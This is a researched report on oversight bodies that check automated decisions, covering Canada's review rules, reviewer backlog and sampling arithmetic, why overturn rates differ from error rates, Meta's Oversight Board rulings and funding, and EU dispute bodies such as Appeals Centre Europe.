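# Oversight boards that review the decisions of AI systems: whom they check, and whether they can keep pace

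## What an oversight body can check, and what limits it

An oversight body is a board, committee, tribunal, regulator or auditor assigned to check an automated system or its decisions. An automated decision is one that software makes about a person, a post or an action, or that a person makes largely on the software's recommendation. Such decisions are routine in public administration. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) reports that in the United States, the Social Security Administration uses algorithms to help evaluate benefit claims, the Internal Revenue Service uses them to pick taxpayers for audit, and parole boards use them to judge who is likely to reoffend. Some of these decisions are wrong, and the people affected often cannot find out how they were made. How much an oversight body can help them depends on when it checks, what it is allowed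 to see and how much time it has.

### Three points of review

One case in Katyal's essay concerns a twenty-seven-year-old woman in West Virginia with severe developmental disabilities. Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, paid for her care. When a private vendor began using a proprietary algorithm, her funds fell from $130,000 to $72,000, and she could no longer stay in her family home.

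Somebody could have stepped in before the algorithm went into use, or when it produced the new figure but before the cut took effect, or after she complained. Canada has rules for each of these moments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* governs software that makes or supports administrative decisions in federal institutions, and it gives a fair idea of what each kind of review involves. (The details here come from the text in force before June 2025, when, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, an amendment strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials.)

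Review before use means examining a system before anyone releases or uses it. A Canadian department must first publish an impact assessment, which places the system on one of four levels according to how serious and reversible its effects are. Above the lowest level, the department must normally consult at least one qualified expert, or at least two at the highest level, and publish the review or a summary before the system starts. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) proposes a stricter rule, under which an agency would have to justify in writing both the algorithm and any human check it plans to rely on, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved that justification. Review at this stage can catch a defect in a funding formula before it affects anyone. But the experts are working from tests and forecasts,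 and a formula that performs well on test data may still fail for a household unlike any in the data.

At the point of decision, a person examines each recommendation before it takes effect and may override it. Canada requires a human to make the final decision at its two upper levels, and the European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight. The reviewer sees the actual case, but every decision needs its own review. The reviewer may also defer to the system. This deference, or automation bias, means accepting a system's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. Green describes two forms of it: people fail to act because the system raised no alert, or they follow its advice despite contrary evidence.

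An appeal challenges an existing decision. The woman in West Virginia went to court and won. The vendor had given no information about the factors in its algorithm and no reasons specific to her, and the court held that this secrecy created an unacceptable risk of depriving people of benefits arbitrarily or by mistake. Appeals are valuable mainly because appellants can bring facts that neither the software nor an official had. Green objects that appeals put the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed. Many of them lack the money or knowledge to appeal, and the remedy can be slow.

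### Five properties of an oversight body

Two bodies that review the same software at the same point may still differ greatly in how useful they are to the people affected. Five properties account for most of the difference.

An oversight body's mandate determines what it may examine and who can start a review. Some bodies may look only at individual decisions, while others may examine the model and the rules behind them. A tribunal limited to individual decisions could restore money to one claimant after another without being able to investigate why the same formula keeps failing.

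Access to information covers whether reviewers may see the data about the person, the reasons for the result, the code, the test results and the record of earlier decisions. Vendors often resist disclosure by claiming trade secrets, a practice that Katyal calls "information insulation". The Canadian directive requires a department, when it licenses proprietary software, to make sure that the government keeps the right to access and test the software for an audit, an investigation or a court case, and to let outside parties do the same.

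An oversight body's power to bring about changes ranges from advice to a veto. A decision is binding if the overseen organisation has agreed, or is legally required, to carry it out; otherwise it is a recommendation. An order's effect also depends on whether it can change the system itself or only the case under review. In Canada, a system at the highest impact level may not operate without approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

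An oversight body is independent to the extent that the organisation it oversees does not control its appointments, removals, funding or access to information. Canadian departments commission the expert reviews of their own systems, and the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* is partly intended to help them do so. The directive also accepts a contracted vendor as a qualified expert, and even an honest vendor may be influenced by the prospect of another contract.

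Capacity is the number of cases an oversight body can examine properly in a given time. It depends on staff, expertise and the time each case needs, and it is the property that laws and charters most easily fail to secure.

### Who oversees the overseers

An oversight body can be lazy, biased or captured by the organisation it is supposed to check. The Roman poet Juvenal raised this worry when he asked who would guard the guards. Earlier, in Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon had found it absurd that a guardian should need guarding. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), the economist Leonid Hurwicz observed that if every guardian needs a guardian, the result is an infinite regress. Letting one guardian watch several others does not obviously help, because the capacity for guarding may run out.

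Hurwicz thought the regress could be avoided. If the officials who enforce a law are corrupt and so are their supervisors, but the supervisors are elected, voters can remove them. The people whom the law protects then become the top level of guardians. Guards can also watch each other in a circle, with the first watching the last, though this works only if watching produces honest behaviour, which Hurwicz assumes. Ambition may also lead officials to enforce the law. He tells of an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up through their supervisors, until higher judicial officials, none of them elected, set up a sting that led to arrests and prosecutions. The sting advanced those officials' careers and protected them from blame. Finally, Hurwicz thought that some people, though few, are honest and have the standing to make others behave. He called them "intervenors".

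Institutions have several familiar ways to stop the regress in which every overseer needs another overseer. Whoever controls appointments and funding can replace bad overseers, which helps only if the organisation under review doesn't hold that control. Published reasons let lawyers, journalists and researchers check the overseers' work without holding any office. A second appeal adds another layer of review, but only for cases that remain in dispute. Legal liability brings in the courts, whose judges answer to higher courts and, in some places, to voters. All of these methods depend on an outsider noticing that something has gone wrong, so they are weaker when the overseers work in secret.

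A more direct test is to slip known errors into the stream of cases and count how many the reviewers catch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents (software that carries out tasks with some autonomy), recommends this method. It doesn't require a second full layer of review, though somebody still has to plant the errors and read the results.

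### How a backlog grows

Suppose an appeal body receives 1,000 cases a week and each takes half an hour to examine properly, for a total of 500 hours. Twelve reviewers working 35 hours each supply 420 hours, enough for 840 cases, so the backlog grows by 160 cases a week. After a year it stands at 8,320, and a new case waits about ten weeks for review. Hiring three more reviewers would stop the growth, but the team could then clear only 50 backlogged cases a week, so eliminating the backlog would take more than three years.

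In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) writes the general condition as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of cases in a period, L is the reviewer time each case needs, and C is the reviewer time available. When V × L exceeds C, some cases go without review or all of them get less review.

Meeting the condition narrowly is not enough either, because cases arrive irregularly and some take far longer than others. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory. The average wait before work on a case begins is

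W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m

where ρ is the share of the reviewers' time that incoming work takes up, m is the average time the team spends on a case, and c measures how much that time varies (its standard deviation divided by its mean). Take a single specialist who needs a day per case on average, with c equal to 1. If the specialist is busy 80% of the time, a case waits four days on average. At 95% it waits nineteen. At 100% the formula breaks down, and waits grow without limit.

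A backlog shows up in the statistics, but reviewers can eliminate it by checking less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, this is rational. As the queue lengthens, reviewers let more of the low- and middle-risk outputs through unchecked and spend less effort on the rest. The twelve reviewers above could close all 1,000 cases a week by giving each 25 minutes instead of 30, and the number of cases closed would not reflect the shorter reviews. The model is theoretical, but there is some evidence from patent offices. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. Afterwards they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were on average less likely to be valid.

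Naito's main result is that if the review load grows by a constant percentage each year while hiring adds a constant number of reviewers, the load eventually exceeds capacity. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays fixed, doubling the staff at the outset delays this by only 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the load delays it by only 11.4. Slowing the growth delays it far more. Naito has not calibrated the model to any institution, and it applies where anybody may submit material and software makes submitting easy. In patent filing, for example, applications to the Japan Patent Office reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's figure, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. An institution that controls its own caseload may be able to hire fast enough.

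Controlling how much work comes in helps an overseer a good deal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a maximum load per reviewer, above which the organisation must slow the system down, pause its less important agents or add reviewers. A company can impose such a rule on its own software, but an outside appeal body usually cannot limit the number of cases it receives.

### What a small sample can measure

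Estimating how often a system errs takes much less work than examining every decision. Suppose a system gets a proportion p of its decisions wrong. The chance that n randomly chosen decisions contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So if reviewers check 3/p random decisions perfectly and find no error, they can exclude an error rate above p with 95% confidence. They need 300 decisions to exclude a rate above 1%, and 3,000 to exclude one above 0.1%. These numbers are practically the same whether the system has made a hundred thousand decisions or a billion. At half an hour each, 300 checks take 150 hours, or two days' work for the twelve reviewers.

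Drug researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that did not appear in a trial, and their cautions apply here too. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methodological guide, tells review authors to ask first how thorough the search for harm was. A reviewer who misses half of all errors and finds none in a sample of 300 can exclude only an error rate above 2%. Averages can also hide a badly treated minority. As *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes, the rule works for subgroups too, but each subgroup needs its own sample, so testing ten groups at the 1% level takes 3,000 checks.

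The sample must also contain no errors. If it contains any, estimating the error rate precisely takes many more cases. *How many to sample?*, a statistical guide to monitoring animal welfare, gives figures for a true rate of 5%. An observer needs about 456 cases to be 95% confident that the rate is below 7%, and 5,711 to be equally confident that it is below 5.5%.

Sampling does little for the people the system has wronged. At an error rate of 1%, 10,000 of a million decisions are wrong, and a sample of 300 would contain about three of them. Appeals are needed to find the others.

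### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

Appeals are a poor way to measure a system. The overturn rate is the share of reviewed decisions that an oversight body reverses. People who appeal are not a random sample of those who received a decision, so this rate is not the share of all decisions that are wrong, though people quote it as if it were.

Take two invented agencies, each of which refuses 100,000 applications by software. Assume that the appeal body always reaches the right answer.

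| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 200 | 200 |
| Appeals against correct refusals | 100 | 100 |
| Overturn rate | 67% | 67% |
| Error rate | 2% | 20% |

Agency B could make ten times as many mistakes as agency A and still have the same overturn rate. This would happen if one in ten of A's wrongly refused applicants appealed but only one in a hundred of B's did, perhaps because B's letters give no reasons or its applicants cannot afford help. If B wrote clearer letters, appeals and reversals would both rise, and B would look worse in the newspapers even though it had made no more mistakes. Drug regulators face the same difficulty with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the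 regulators' guidance advises against using such reports to calculate how often side effects occur.

The 200 reversals prove that each agency made at least 200 mistakes, and reading them may show what kind. To estimate how many more there are, a reviewer has to draw cases at random from all the refusals, including uncontested ones. In 300 such cases from each agency, a careful reviewer would expect to find about six errors at Agency A and about sixty at Agency B.

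## Meta's Oversight Board: a few binding rulings on billions of posts

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, uses software and human moderators to decide which posts break its rules. A user whose appeal to Meta fails can take the decision to the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds but does not run. The Board can overrule Meta on a particular post, but it can only advise on the rules and software behind the decision.

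### How the Board works

Meta, then called Facebook, announced the Oversight Board in 2018, while facing criticism over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and hate speech during the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar. The Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a report on its first five years, says that people inside the company accepted that executives should not make such consequential decisions on their own. The Board chose its first cases in October 2020. Its members serve fixed terms and include academics, media veterans and civil society figures, according to Geo News' *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results*.

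Meta funds the Board through a trust so that it cannot punish an unwelcome ruling by taking its money back. It contributed $130 million in 2019 and later promised another $150 million. According to the Oversight Board, the trust's terms make these contributions irrevocable and allow them to be spent only on the Board's work. The arrangement does not require Meta to contribute again.

Users and Meta submit cases, and the Board selects which ones to hear. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists three kinds of decision, all binding. A standard decision examines a post at length and includes recommendations. A summary decision covers a case in which Meta reversed its original decision after the Board selected the case. In urgent cases, the Board can issue an expedited decision within 30 days of accepting the case, as it did in 2023 when it overturned Meta's removal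 of a video showing a kidnapping during the Hamas-led attack on Israel. Meta may also ask for a policy advisory opinion on a general question.

The Board's recommendations do not bind Meta, though Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days. The Board relies on Meta to answer questions about each case, and it concedes that it never gets as much access or influence as it would like.

### One video, ten months

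The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) follows a case from the first report to the ruling. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a short video of a Labour councillor in Scotland, apparently made with AI, in which she seems to say that refugees are welcome even if they commit rape. The video looks realistic, though the sound does not quite match the movements of her face. The councillor and another person reported it. Meta's systems, which rank reports for human review, gave these too low a priority for anyone to examine. Both appealed to Meta, and again no human reviewed the video. The second person then appealed to the Board.

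When the Board raised the case, Meta considered the video and decided to leave it up without an AI label. Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* reports that Meta told the Board that none of its "trusted partner" organisations had flagged the video and that the video did not seem to interfere with voting.

On September 17, 2026, the Board overruled Meta. A majority held that the video collectively accused refugees of serious sexual crimes, which Meta's rules on hateful conduct forbid. A minority thought the video targeted the councillor's supposed opinions, and that political speech deserved more protection. The members also disagreed about what to do with such a video if it did not count as hate speech. Most wanted a prominent "High Risk AI" label, some preferred a milder one, and others would have removed the video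 as misinformation.

The Oversight Board gives only the month of the post, so the ruling came between 291 and 320 days after it was posted. The expedited route would not have shortened the early stages, since its 30 days begin only when the Board accepts a case. A ruling ten months later can settle what the rule means, but it comes too late to stop a video from spreading. The Board observes in its five-year report, when discussing another part of Meta's system, that harmful posts spread most in their first days.

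The Board decided a second deepfake case on the same day. It concerned a television interview with a young campaigner for menstrual health education, which somebody had altered to ridicule her. According to Engadget, Meta automatically closed a report about the video and then an appeal, and removed the video for bullying only after the Board became involved. The Board ruled 91 days after selecting the case on June 18, the date given in Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026). That count excludes the time taken by the earlier report and appeal to Meta. The video was part of a wider campaign of mockery, and some of the material drew tens of millions of views, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security*.

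These cases went wrong in different ways. Meta's treatment of the campaigner's video changed once the Board drew attention to it, so a competent moderator might have settled the matter months earlier. In the councillor's case, Meta reviewed its decision and still disagreed. More moderators would not have helped her unless they read the rule as the Board did. A third case, from 2026, resembles hers. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more* describes a sexualised AI video of a woman on Instagram, which two users had reported. After the Board intervened, Meta restricted the video to adults but would not remove it, because the woman, who had already closed her account, had not reported it herself. The Board ordered Meta to take it down.

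### Fifty-three decisions in a year

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that Facebook and Instagram users produced hundreds of billions of items in three months. Meta removed less than 1% of them. It estimated that more than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so by that estimate about one removal in ten was a mistake. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* gives Meta's count of these mistakes as more than 36.5 million on Facebook and more than 16.2 million on Instagram.

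The Board published 32 standard, 19 summary and 2 expedited decisions in all of 2024, along with one policy advisory opinion, according to Meta's report on the Board for the second half of that year. If 2024 was typical, Meta makes about a million mistaken removals in a single quarter for each decision the Board publishes in a year. Some decisions cover several posts, but that hardly changes the ratio. The ratio also leaves out posts that Meta wrongly left up, such as the councillor's video.

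Hiring more people could not close this gap. Even if the Board decided a thousand times as many cases, it would decide only 53,000 a year. In February 2024, Meta received more than 7 million appeals from people whose posts it had removed under its hateful conduct rules alone.

In each of the 19 summary decisions, which make up more than a third of the year's decisions, Meta reversed itself after the Board had selected the case. Those users got a reversal mainly because the Board selected their cases, which does not help people with equally good cases that it never picks.

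The Board's cases also don't show how often Meta errs, because they come from selected appeals and referrals. The one-in-ten figure is Meta's own. As the sampling arithmetic above implies, an outsider could check it roughly by drawing a few hundred removals at random. Meta's error rate can also change quickly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug had more than doubled the number of wrongful removals during a very brief part of the last quarter of 2025. A sudden failure like this can do harm long before a case about it reaches the Board.

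### How one case can change many decisions

In response to these numbers, the Board says it chooses cases for what they reveal about Meta's systems. The clearest example involves Meta's matching banks. When a human moderator decides that an image or video breaks the rules, Meta can add it to a bank. Software then compares new posts with the bank and removes every copy. If the moderator was wrong, the software repeats the mistake for each copy.

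This happened to a cartoon about police violence in Colombia, on which the Board ruled in 2022. The Board recommended that Meta re-examine banked images when many users successfully appealed their removal, and delete the wrong entries quickly. Meta set up a team to manage the banks better and introduced a way to detect sudden spikes in removals of harmless content. The Board says a wrong entry can affect thousands or even millions of posts, so deleting one may do more good than decades of individual rulings. A successful appeal now helps to find the faulty entry as well as restoring the appellant's post.

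Another recommendation followed the Board's finding in 2021 that Meta's systems were wrongly removing breast cancer awareness posts because they failed to detect text laid over images. Meta responded with a new classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories, for health content on Instagram. Over 28 days in 2023, the classifier sent human reviewers an additional 1,000 posts related to breast cancer that the older system would have removed. That is a small number for a platform of Instagram's size, and the Oversight Board does not say how many of the posts the reviewers kept up. Meta has since reported that the classifier improved its handling of images with text more generally.

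The Board can affect even more posts when it gets Meta to change a rule. During protests in Iran in 2022, Meta treated the slogan "marg bar Khamenei" as a threat, since it can mean "death to Khamenei", the country's Supreme Leader. The Board read it as "down with Khamenei", and Meta agreed to allow it in the context of the protests. Instagram posts containing the slogan then rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts. The Board also advised Meta to stop automatically removing posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", near the name of a person Meta had designated as dangerous. The word had led to more removals worldwide than any other. After Meta adopted most of the advice, the Board's data team found that the daily number of posts containing the word and receiving over 50,000 views rose by 19.5%. These before-and-after comparisons cannot fully isolate the effect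 of a new rule, since wars and protests also change how often people use these words.

Some of the Board's recommendations concern Meta's own review queues. Meta's cross-check programme gave posts by influential users extra reviews before removing them. These reviews had fallen so far behind that some harmful posts stayed online for weeks or months. The Board made 32 recommendations about the programme in a policy advisory opinion. Meta later reported that, for 90% of review tasks created in the first half of 2023, resolution took 96% less time than in the previous half-year. The data came from Meta, but a quiet half-year is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

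### Who counts the recommendations

By its fifth anniversary, the Oversight Board had issued more than 300 recommendations, and it says Meta had implemented 75% of them. The Board's data team tracks implementation using its own method and publishes the results, but it has to ask Meta for much of the proof because only Meta can see inside its systems.

Meta keeps a separate count, which measures something different. Its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) counts 326 recommendations that the company had answered by the end of 2025. Meta says it has committed to implementing 80% of these or to exploring whether it can, so the figure includes changes it may never make.

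Meta also marks some recommendations "complete" without having met the Board's test. In one, the Board wanted researchers and journalists who had used CrowdTangle, Meta's earlier tool for studying posts, to get access to its replacement, the Meta Content Library, within three weeks of applying. It would count this as implemented when Meta supplied a full list of former users and showed that at least 75% had received access in time. In the appendix to its report for the second half of 2025, Meta described a new application portal, declined to share the list on privacy grounds, and recorded the recommendation as partly implemented and complete. In a related recommendation, the Board called for a survey showing that at least 75% of users found the new library adequate for their research. Meta pointed to improvements in the tool, reported no survey result, and closed that recommendation too.

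This makes the Board's separate count valuable, but a percentage gives a clearer notification the same weight as a change in what Meta's software removes. The Board has had less success when requesting data that would let outsiders judge accuracy. Meta has not published the data it uses to evaluate how it enforces its rules on violence and incitement, and it has only partly explained how confident a classifier must be to remove a post without human review.

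### The first ruling on a permanent ban

The Board reviewed Meta's suspension of Donald Trump in its first year, but until 2026 it had never ruled on a permanent ban. People who lost an entire account could not appeal to the Board, although they may have lost years of contacts or a business with it. In January 2026 Meta referred a permanent ban to the Board for the first time. Meta had no public rulebook for these bans, according to Tech Brew (2026), and wanted the Board's advice.

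In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), published on June 4, the Oversight Board upheld Meta's ban of an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers but criticised how Meta had reached the decision. Two of the account's posts showed a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta reviewed the threats only after the journalist had complained to employees she knew. The Board wrote that a target without such contacts would have had no recourse.

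The Board also objected to how Meta treats account holders. One of Meta's public pages gave five strikes as the threshold for a 30-day ban on creating content, while another gave ten. On Instagram, the only penalty short of a permanent ban was a restriction on live broadcasts, which Meta had imposed on this user ten times. His threats appeared in ordinary posts, so the restriction probably could not have stopped him.

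More than 750 people submitted comments that met the Board's terms. Many said they did not know why Meta had banned them, or that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child abuse material. Some thought software had decided even their appeals. The Board could not help them individually because its charter and bylaws do not let it hear users' appeals about accounts. Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued principles for the industry instead of formal recommendations to Meta. Before the pilot, Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* reported that the Board and Meta had not yet decided whether to allow users to appeal decisions about their accounts to the Board.

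### Language models as moderators

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would hand more moderation to advanced AI systems. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while earlier ones covered about 80 languages. In early tests, a system for detecting adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as much prohibited content as human reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta promises to switch to "AI-first enforcement" only where the new technology consistently beats its existing methods. People will still write the rules, evaluate the systems and make the hardest decisions, including final decisions on appeals against account bans.

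In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, cautiously favour the approach. They say it could reduce wrongful removals, provide better explanations and improve moderation in languages that Meta has served poorly. But they warn that the models still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and may be biased or make things up. They ask for regular audits of the models' real performance and want Meta to publish its test results.

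If Meta's test results hold up, the new systems could prevent far more mistakes than the Board could ever correct, and the co-chairs are right not to oppose them. But the results are Meta's own, and Meta has also begun to use AI to measure how much prohibited content remains on its platforms. If that AI misses the same kinds of content as the enforcement systems, prohibited posts could stay up without being counted in Meta's statistics.

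The Board may get a closer look at the new moderation systems than it had at the old ones. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on October 1, announced research on moderation by large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots. The study will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new system, and the Board has invited comments on how to audit such systems and when they should pass a post to a human. This brings the Board closer to examining the system itself, which is hard to do well through individual appeals. Because the access is confidential, outsiders will have to judge the work by whatever evidence the Board can publish.

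### Who pays for the Board

In April 2026 Platformer reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta might stop funding the Board after 2028 (*Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*). Meta had already cut its funding significantly for 2026 and signalled further cuts for the next two years. Staff expected layoffs, and Meta had been referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board. One option was for the trust to create a new body to do similar work for other technology companies.

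Meta replied that "nothing has changed" and pointed to its commitment to fund the Board through 2028. But a source told Engadget (*Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*) that Meta had handed over only half of a reduced payment for 2028 while talks about the Board's future continued. An irrevocable trust protects money already in it much better than money Meta has promised but not paid.

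On May 28, Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had agreed to add enough money to secure the Board's operations through 2028. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* puts the new funding at $13 million and cites Reuters, but Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) and Tolomia's *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (2026) both say that the Board did not disclose the amount. The $13 million is therefore best treated as unconfirmed. Reuters also reports that in 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years.

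The agreement removed the immediate danger, since the Board's five-year report had described its operations as fully funded only up to 2027. It did not settle what would happen after 2028, a question Platformer had raised.

Critics doubt that such a small and dependent body can hold Meta to account. According to headlines collected on Platformer's *Oversight Board* page, its influence is waning and few people are satisfied with it after five years. The criticism is hard to answer if the aim is to give individual users a remedy. Appeals Centre Europe, which hears disputes from users in the European Union, received more than 24,000 of them in the year to March 2026, although its decisions do not bind the platforms.

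The Board replies that each ruling defends a principle as well as a post. Carozza adds that continuous review keeps human judgement involved in decisions that software increasingly has to make. The matching banks and the "shaheed" opinion support the Board's claim, since both led to changes well beyond the original posts, but those wider changes came through recommendations that Meta was free to refuse.

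There is little sign so far that its funding has softened the Board's rulings. Less than four months after the renewal, the Board called Meta's rules on AI content "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and made twelve recommendations across the two deepfake cases. But Engadget reports that Meta has declined to adopt many of the Board's recent recommendations on AI labels and has made few changes to the labels. Meta's response to the latest twelve is due by mid-November.

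## Europe's dispute bodies: many rulings that platforms may ignore

The Oversight Board decides a few dozen cases a year, and Meta has to carry out its rulings. Article 21 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, the law that governs online platforms, lets anyone in the Union take a platform's decision to an independent dispute body. These bodies rule on thousands of cases, but platforms may disregard the rulings.

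### What the law requires

The text that the Council of the EU (2022) published lets people take a dispute to any certified body that handles their kind of case if a platform restricted their posts or account, or left up a post they had reported. They can still go to court. Platforms must also run their own complaints system, in which qualified staff supervise the decisions so that software alone does not settle them. Micro and small companies are exempt.

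A national regulator, called the Digital Services Coordinator, certifies each dispute body for up to five years. The body must be independent of platforms and users, have the necessary expertise, follow fair, published rules and work quickly. It may not link its members' pay to the outcome of cases. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine bodies in eight countries. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, certified another in May 2026, according to its *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies*.

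Users pay nothing or a nominal fee. If the platform loses, it pays all the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses owes the platform nothing unless the user clearly acted in bad faith. In practice the bodies usually charge only the platforms, whoever wins, according to *DSA decoded #8* (2025), a guide for platforms by the law firm Freshfields. Since users choose the body and platforms pay for it, a body could attract business by ruling for users. The law limits this incentive by capping fees at the body's costs, though a body still needs cases to survive.

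A dispute body has 90 days from receiving a complaint to decide it, or 180 if the dispute is highly complex. Both sides must engage with the body in good faith, and a platform may refuse to engage only if a dispute about the same content on the same grounds has already been resolved. But the body cannot impose a binding settlement.

### Seven in ten decisions came without a review

Appeals Centre Europe, a non-profit company in Dublin, hears disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. It decides whether a platform applied its own rules correctly, taking human rights into account, but does not rule on whether content is illegal. Its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) records more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 fell within the centre's scope and contained enough information to process. The centre made 10,285 decisions, which took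 65 days on average.

In 2,907 of these decisions, the Centre examined the content. It upheld the platform in 1,193 of them and overturned it in 1,714, or 59%. The other 7,378 were default decisions. The Centre asks the platform for the content in each dispute, and if nothing arrives within 30 days, it may rule for the user without examining the case. Counting default decisions as reversals would raise the overturn rate to 88%, but they show only that the platform sent no content, and its original decision may have been right.

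The three main kinds of dispute had very different outcomes. Appeals Centre Europe gives rounded figures for each, and the number of default decisions on accounts is calculated from them by subtraction.

| | Eligible disputes | Content reviewed | Default decisions | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts left up | nearly 5,000 | over 2,100 | about 1,100 | 63% |
| Posts removed | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | about 1,200 | 52% |
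| Accounts suspended | over 5,000 | under 150 | about 5,000 | 35% |

When a post is still online, the Centre can view it through the user's link without the platform's help. It cannot do this for a deleted post or a closed account, which largely explains why it reviewed so many of the posts that platforms had left up and so few suspensions.

The 59% is an overturn rate, not an error rate, and it depends on who brought the cases. Three civil society organisations that campaign against hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes, and the Centre overturned the platform's decision in 68% of them. Without these cases, the overall rate would be about 54%.

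### Why platforms did not send the content

When an account is suspended, Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Meta supplied it in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. According to the Centre, some platforms say they cannot find the content, even when the user has supplied every detail the platforms had agreed was necessary. Others send something of little use, such as the short biography on the user's profile. Some argue that a ban for repeatedly sharing possibly harmful posts falls outside Article 21, which the Centre disputes.

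The request may also be unsuited to some bans. Most of the eligible cases involved alleged breaches of the platforms' rules on accounts, and a platform may close an account for how it behaves (for being fake, say) rather than for any single post. In such cases, the Centre needs a different kind of evidence, which a better search tool at Meta would not provide.

YouTube sent no content in the Centre's first ten months. A spokesperson said this was because the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing user data, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. The two have since finalised a data-sharing agreement, which removed at least part of this obstacle, and YouTube has begun to send content. It still maintains that comments fall outside the Act.

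Some of the difficulty is technical. Meta can give users a reference number that lets it find the disputed content automatically. TikTok had no such number in the period covered by Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report November 2024 to August 2025* (2025), so staff had to look for each post by hand. TikTok disputes took 118 days on average, about twice as long as Facebook disputes. Freshfields adds that platforms must deal with several bodies, each with its own procedures, formats and languages, and cannot predict how many cases will arrive.

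These burdens are real, but they don't fully explain why the largest companies supplied so little. The platforms won about two-thirds of the account disputes that the Centre did review, so they might have won many of the others by sending the evidence. But a default decision also does a platform little harm because the platform need not follow it, whereas a defendant who fails to appear in an ordinary court can face a binding judgment.

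### Would more reviewers have helped?

Extra staff could not have examined posts that the Centre never received. In August 2025, the Centre started to issue default decisions, which let it close cases that had been waiting for content. Its monthly decisions jumped from 110 to 818 as a result, but its capacity to review posts had not suddenly grown.

The missing content also makes it hard to judge the Centre's capacity. If platforms had sent everything, the same number of decisions would have required about three and a half times as many reviews, and the Centre's published figures don't show whether its staff could have managed that. Unlike a tribunal with a fixed budget, the Centre charges platforms for each dispute it decides, so its income can grow with its work.

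The Centre had roughly 1,800 cases open at once, on average. This estimate uses Little's law from queueing theory, which multiplies the number of cases closed each day (about 28) by the average number of days each one takes (65). It assumes that eligible cases arrive as fast as the Centre closes them.

The Centre received about 1,600 eligible disputes in March 2026, nine times as many as in April 2025. With intake growing, one would expect more open cases than the steady-flow estimate, and subtracting the year's decisions from its eligible disputes does leave somewhat more, about 2,100. If intake stayed at the March level and cases still took 65 days, the open caseload would settle at around 3,300.

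The 65-day average is within the legal limit, and Appeals Centre Europe says cases can take from two weeks to three months. The Centre may spend up to 30 days of that time waiting for the platform. It had earlier reported an average of 19 days for disputes received in August 2025, but those figures stopped at the end of August, so they probably left out the slower August cases.

### What platforms do with the decisions

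Some users do get their posts or accounts restored. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude even though the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The Centre sided with the photographer, and Meta restored the picture in March. TikTok also restored a Romanian user's account after the Centre found that the video that led to the suspension had not degraded any protected group.

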